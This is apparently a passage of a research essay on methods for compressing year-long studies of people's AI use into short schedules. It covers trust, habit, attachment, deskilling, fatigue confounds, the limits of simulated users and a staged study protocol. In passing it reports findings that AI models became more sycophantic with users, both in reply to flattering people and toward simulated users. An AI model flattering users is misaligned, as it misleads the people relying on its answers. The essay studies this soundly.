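Familiarity and declining novelty are easy to confuse. *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of 12 graduate students using an AI agent for daily planning, suggests that users may notice recurring patterns in an AI's questions and gradually lose interest, even when the wording varies. Noticing the patterns would take a certain number of sessions, but not necessarily a certain number of days. But interest may recover during a break, as animals' responses to a repeated noise do. To separate the two effects, researchers could wait two weeks after people's last session, then ask them to pick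 out the model's writing and rate another conversation. If people still recognise the style but enjoy the conversation more than the last one, familiarity has lasted and interest has recovered.

For trust, the important question is how soon people learn of a mistake. *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) describes Bonnie Muir's older model, in which trust grows as a machine repeatedly performs well and falls when it fails. The paper suggests that such models are no longer enough to explain people's behavior with conversational AI. Ru's untested theory, in *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026), is that after one serious error a person may start checking answers instead of accepting them, even if they use AI as much as before.

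If either account is right, trust depends on the errors people notice. If 1 session in 100 contains a serious error, about 41 percent of people would encounter at least one over 52 sessions, whatever the schedule. People notice immediately when a program crashes, so compression might work for coding. But if an error in a tax return goes unnoticed for a month, nobody on a 13-day schedule would learn of it before their last session. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues describe some experimental evidence that feedback matters. In a study of medical diagnosis, people's later accuracy without AI varied with the kind of AI support they had received, particularly whether it included feedback on each case.

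Habits form when people repeat an action in the same situation, such as opening a chatbot whenever they have a difficult email to write. In 13 days, a participant has only 13 mornings and perhaps two difficult emails to write. Researchers can schedule four sessions a day, but participants may then learn to respond to the study's reminders rather than to situations in their daily lives. Habits that form slowly could also explain why the 14-day break from ChatGPT reduced loneliness more among people with older accounts.

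The early stages of attachment may need only a few sessions, since closeness rose over five days in the trial by Akbulut and colleagues. In *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), 110 people who used AI companions talked to an unfamiliar chatbot once a week for four weeks. The paper presents these sessions as a practical way to reproduce people's responses to their own companions, so four conversations stand in for a much longer relationship. But the participants already had AI companions, so the study can't show that four sessions would produce the same responses in new users. Deeper attachment may also depend on using the AI through events such as a bereavement or a new job, which researchers can't schedule.

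AI use could leave people with less skill because they lose it or because they never acquire it. A student who lets AI solve 20 exercises misses the same practice whether that takes a day or a term, so failure to acquire a skill might depend on the number of interactions rather than elapsed time. An experienced doctor who stops practising a skill loses it as time passes, so fitting more AI sessions into each day wouldn't let researchers observe that loss sooner. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues cite a study in which doctors detected fewer precancerous growths without AI after using it routinely in colonoscopies. That study was observational, so another change at the same time may explain the drop.

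People can start seeing more or less of their friends within days, but losing a friendship takes longer. When Zhao and colleagues tested a two-week break, socialising gradually rose compared with the control group. *Living with AI Companions* surveyed people about a year apart and reports that sustained AI companionship predicted lower well-being through less human interaction. Only 37 percent of the original 1,182 participants returned, and some people may have turned to AI because they were already withdrawing from others. A compressed schedule would also displace human contact in a way that ordinary use wouldn't, because it would take up more of each day.

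### What a crowded schedule adds

Fitting a year of weekly 20-minute conversations into 13 days means having four a day, which takes 80 minutes. People may get tired or bored, write shorter messages and stop reading the answers carefully. Their ratings would then fall for reasons that have little to do with the year of use the researchers want to study.

Fatigue should build up during a day and ease overnight, so researchers can look for it by comparing the first and last sessions of each day, with the order of the tasks randomised. Boredom is harder to detect this way because it may carry over to the next day. Another group could do a similar activity without AI, such as word games, four times a day. If their enjoyment falls as fast as the AI users' does, the crowded schedule is a likelier cause than the AI.

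People on a crowded schedule also have little chance to act on advice before the next session. With four sessions a day for 13 days, 39 of the 51 gaps between sessions start and end on the same day. Someone whose AI suggests talking to their manager may have three more sessions with the AI before seeing the manager. On the weekly schedule, they could try the suggestion, report what happened and get better advice. Resting before the final test gets rid of tiredness, but it can't replace the experience of trying the advice. For a compressed study, researchers should choose tasks that people can finish within the session, such as correcting a paragraph or running a piece of code.

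These side effects can also make two schedules look equivalent when they aren't. Suppose fatigue lowers ratings by 3 points on the 13-day schedule, while rising expectations of AI lower them by 3 points over a year. The final ratings would match despite having different causes. This is another reason to test a third duration. With one session a day for 52 days, there might be little fatigue and little time for expectations to rise, so ratings would be higher.

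### Simulated users

A language model playing a person can have 52 sessions in an hour, but no time passes for the simulated person unless the researchers write it into the simulation. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) describes a model waiting for the next message as in "temporal isolation". *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) tested 18 models and found that even when time had passed between messages, they often failed to allow for it when deciding whether to use a tool or rely on earlier information.

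Researchers who simulate the passage of time have to decide what changes as time passes, and those decisions shape the results. Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, simulated 20 students for up to 50 days. Each school day adds 0.02 to a student's stress, on a scale from 0 to 1. As a student's dependence on AI rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the chance of chatting with a classmate at each opportunity falls from 42 to 30 percent. Because this decline is one of the simulation's rules, the simulation can't test whether AI displaces human contact.

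In all ten of Tamai and Dan's simulated classrooms, students ended up less self-reliant with an affirming chatbot than with no chatbot. But every way of dealing with a worry without AI raises self-reliance in this model, so self-reliance can't fall in the group without a chatbot. Tamai and Dan point this out, and say their variables don't measure effects on human users.

A simulation's rules can also produce spacing effects. *The Geometry of Forgetting* (2026) stored 100 facts in an artificial memory, repeated each fact three times on one of four schedules, and tested recall after 30 simulated days. Wider spacing improved recall only after the researchers added noise that increased with a memory's age.

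Simulating a longer period doesn't by itself separate the number of interactions from elapsed time. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), a test of AI memory, generates 155 sessions per simulated user for a week, 615 for a month and 1,991 for a quarter. The number of sessions rises with the simulated time because each period has 20 to 22 sessions a day.

Simulating a person's sessions with an AI, with no time passing between them, can reproduce a long-term effect only if the effect depends on the number of sessions alone and the simulated person responds to each session as the real one would. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 530 people with simulated versions of them played by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Both groups talked to four AI models and ranked them. The simulated users ranked the models in the same overall order as the people, but chose the same favourite as their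 human counterpart in only 32 percent of trials, where guessing would give 25 percent. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69 percent of the time.

Conversations with simulated users also developed differently from those with people. When a person became more flattering and agreeable, the AI tended to become more so in its next reply, but it became less so when a simulated user did. The human experiment took 52 minutes on average, and a difference like this could add up over a year of sessions. Kirk, Liu and colleagues simulated users with a simple method, and newer methods may do better.

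Other comparisons have found large errors in outcomes that matter for long-term use:

- *Reliance.* Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, used published data on when people accept an AI's answer instead of looking it up. People accepted 90 percent of confidently worded answers about college maths. One simulated user accepted 5 percent and another 95 percent. In a second test with larger models, the best one still missed the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average. All the models were open ones, and the human data came from a single study.
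- *Memory.* In Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026), in *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, 50 people could repeat about 7 digits on average, while every model repeated 20. Asking the models to imitate human memory rarely helped much, but restricting them to four short notes did. The tasks took a single sitting, so they don't show whether a model can imitate forgetting over weeks.
- *Variation and tiredness.* According to *From Blueprint to Reality* (2026), simulated people's responses vary only a twentieth as much as real people's, and their fatigue and passing moods stay roughly constant. Simulated users would therefore miss the side effects of a crowded schedule.

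Simulated users' behaviour can also change with the number of rounds for reasons unrelated to the AI under study. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) examined models playing people with ADHD and found that the models drifted out of character during a conversation. Five kinds of reminder slowed the drift, but none stopped it. Researchers could easily mistake this drift for an effect the conversations would have on real users.

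The schedule may even change what kind of person the model simulates. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a simulated 30-year-old man who talks to a health coach. The model may play him as a serious athlete if the coach is technical, and as someone less active if the coach speaks in general terms. Similarly, a model told that its character talks to a chatbot four times a day might play a lonelier person than one told that the character does so once a week. Any resulting difference between the two conditions would look like an effect of pace. To detect this, Lin and colleagues suggest asking simulated users about traits that the experiment can't change, such as race, and comparing the answers across conditions.

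Searches found no study that compared simulated and real people using AI over several weeks. The closest comparison concerns people talking to each other. In *REALTALK*, Lee, Maharana and colleagues (2025) recruited ten people who each chatted with two partners for about 21 days. They compared these chats with simulated conversations of similar length. The real conversations became more intimate over time, whereas the simulated ones often started out intimate. A study of attachment that uses simulated people might therefore find little growth because the characters were already close at the first session.

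Mitchell and colleagues add that most simulators cover only a few sessions and become less realistic over longer periods. They also argue that simulators can't reveal risks that are absent from the models' training data, which is a serious limitation for studying a new technology.

Simulated users are more useful for studying how the AI itself behaves after many sessions, for example whether it becomes more flattering as it stores more information about someone. Researchers should still check the result with some real conversations. In the comparison by Kirk, Liu and colleagues, the AI models were more sycophantic with simulated users than with people, by 0.41 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

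### A staged protocol

Researchers who want to study a year of weekly AI use in less time could proceed in three stages. Before starting, they should choose the outcomes, a margin for each, and the process they think might make timing matter. Everyone except a waiting group would have 52 sessions with the same version of the AI.

The first stage is a pilot in which one group has four sessions a day for 13 days and the other has one session a day for 52 days. With about 100 people in each group, the pilot can detect only large differences between the schedules. It also shows how many people drop out, how tired they get and whether the sessions have any effect compared with waiting. If the schedules clearly differ by more than the margin, compression has failed for that outcome, and the researchers can either look for a rule or plan a longer study. If the results are similar, they go on to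 the second stage.

In that stage, the researchers add a third duration of 26 weeks, with two sessions a week. They recruit new participants for all three schedules, this time enough for an equivalence test. If the results for every pair of schedules are equivalent within the margin, the 13-day schedule is a reasonable substitute for half a year of use. If the outcome changes steadily with duration, the researchers can fit a rule and publish its prediction for a full year before collecting any data at that duration. If the middle schedule differs from both others, they need to test more durations before relying on a shorter schedule.

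The third stage is an uncompressed group, which has one session a week for a year. It should start at the same time as the second stage because it takes so long. The results from the shorter schedules then serve as a forecast to check against this group's results. That check is weak if the group is small. With 100 people on the weekly schedule and 429 on the 13-day one, the researchers have an 80 percent chance of showing equivalence only if the equivalence margin is at least 0.33 standard deviations.

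Later studies of the same outcome could use the 13-day schedule alone, but they should keep a weekly group whenever the AI or the kind of participant changes substantially. People may react to a voice companion at a different pace from a text one, and teenagers may react at a different pace from adults. If a weekly group's result at the end of the year falls outside the margin, the researchers should report that result instead of the forecast and stop using the short schedule for that outcome.
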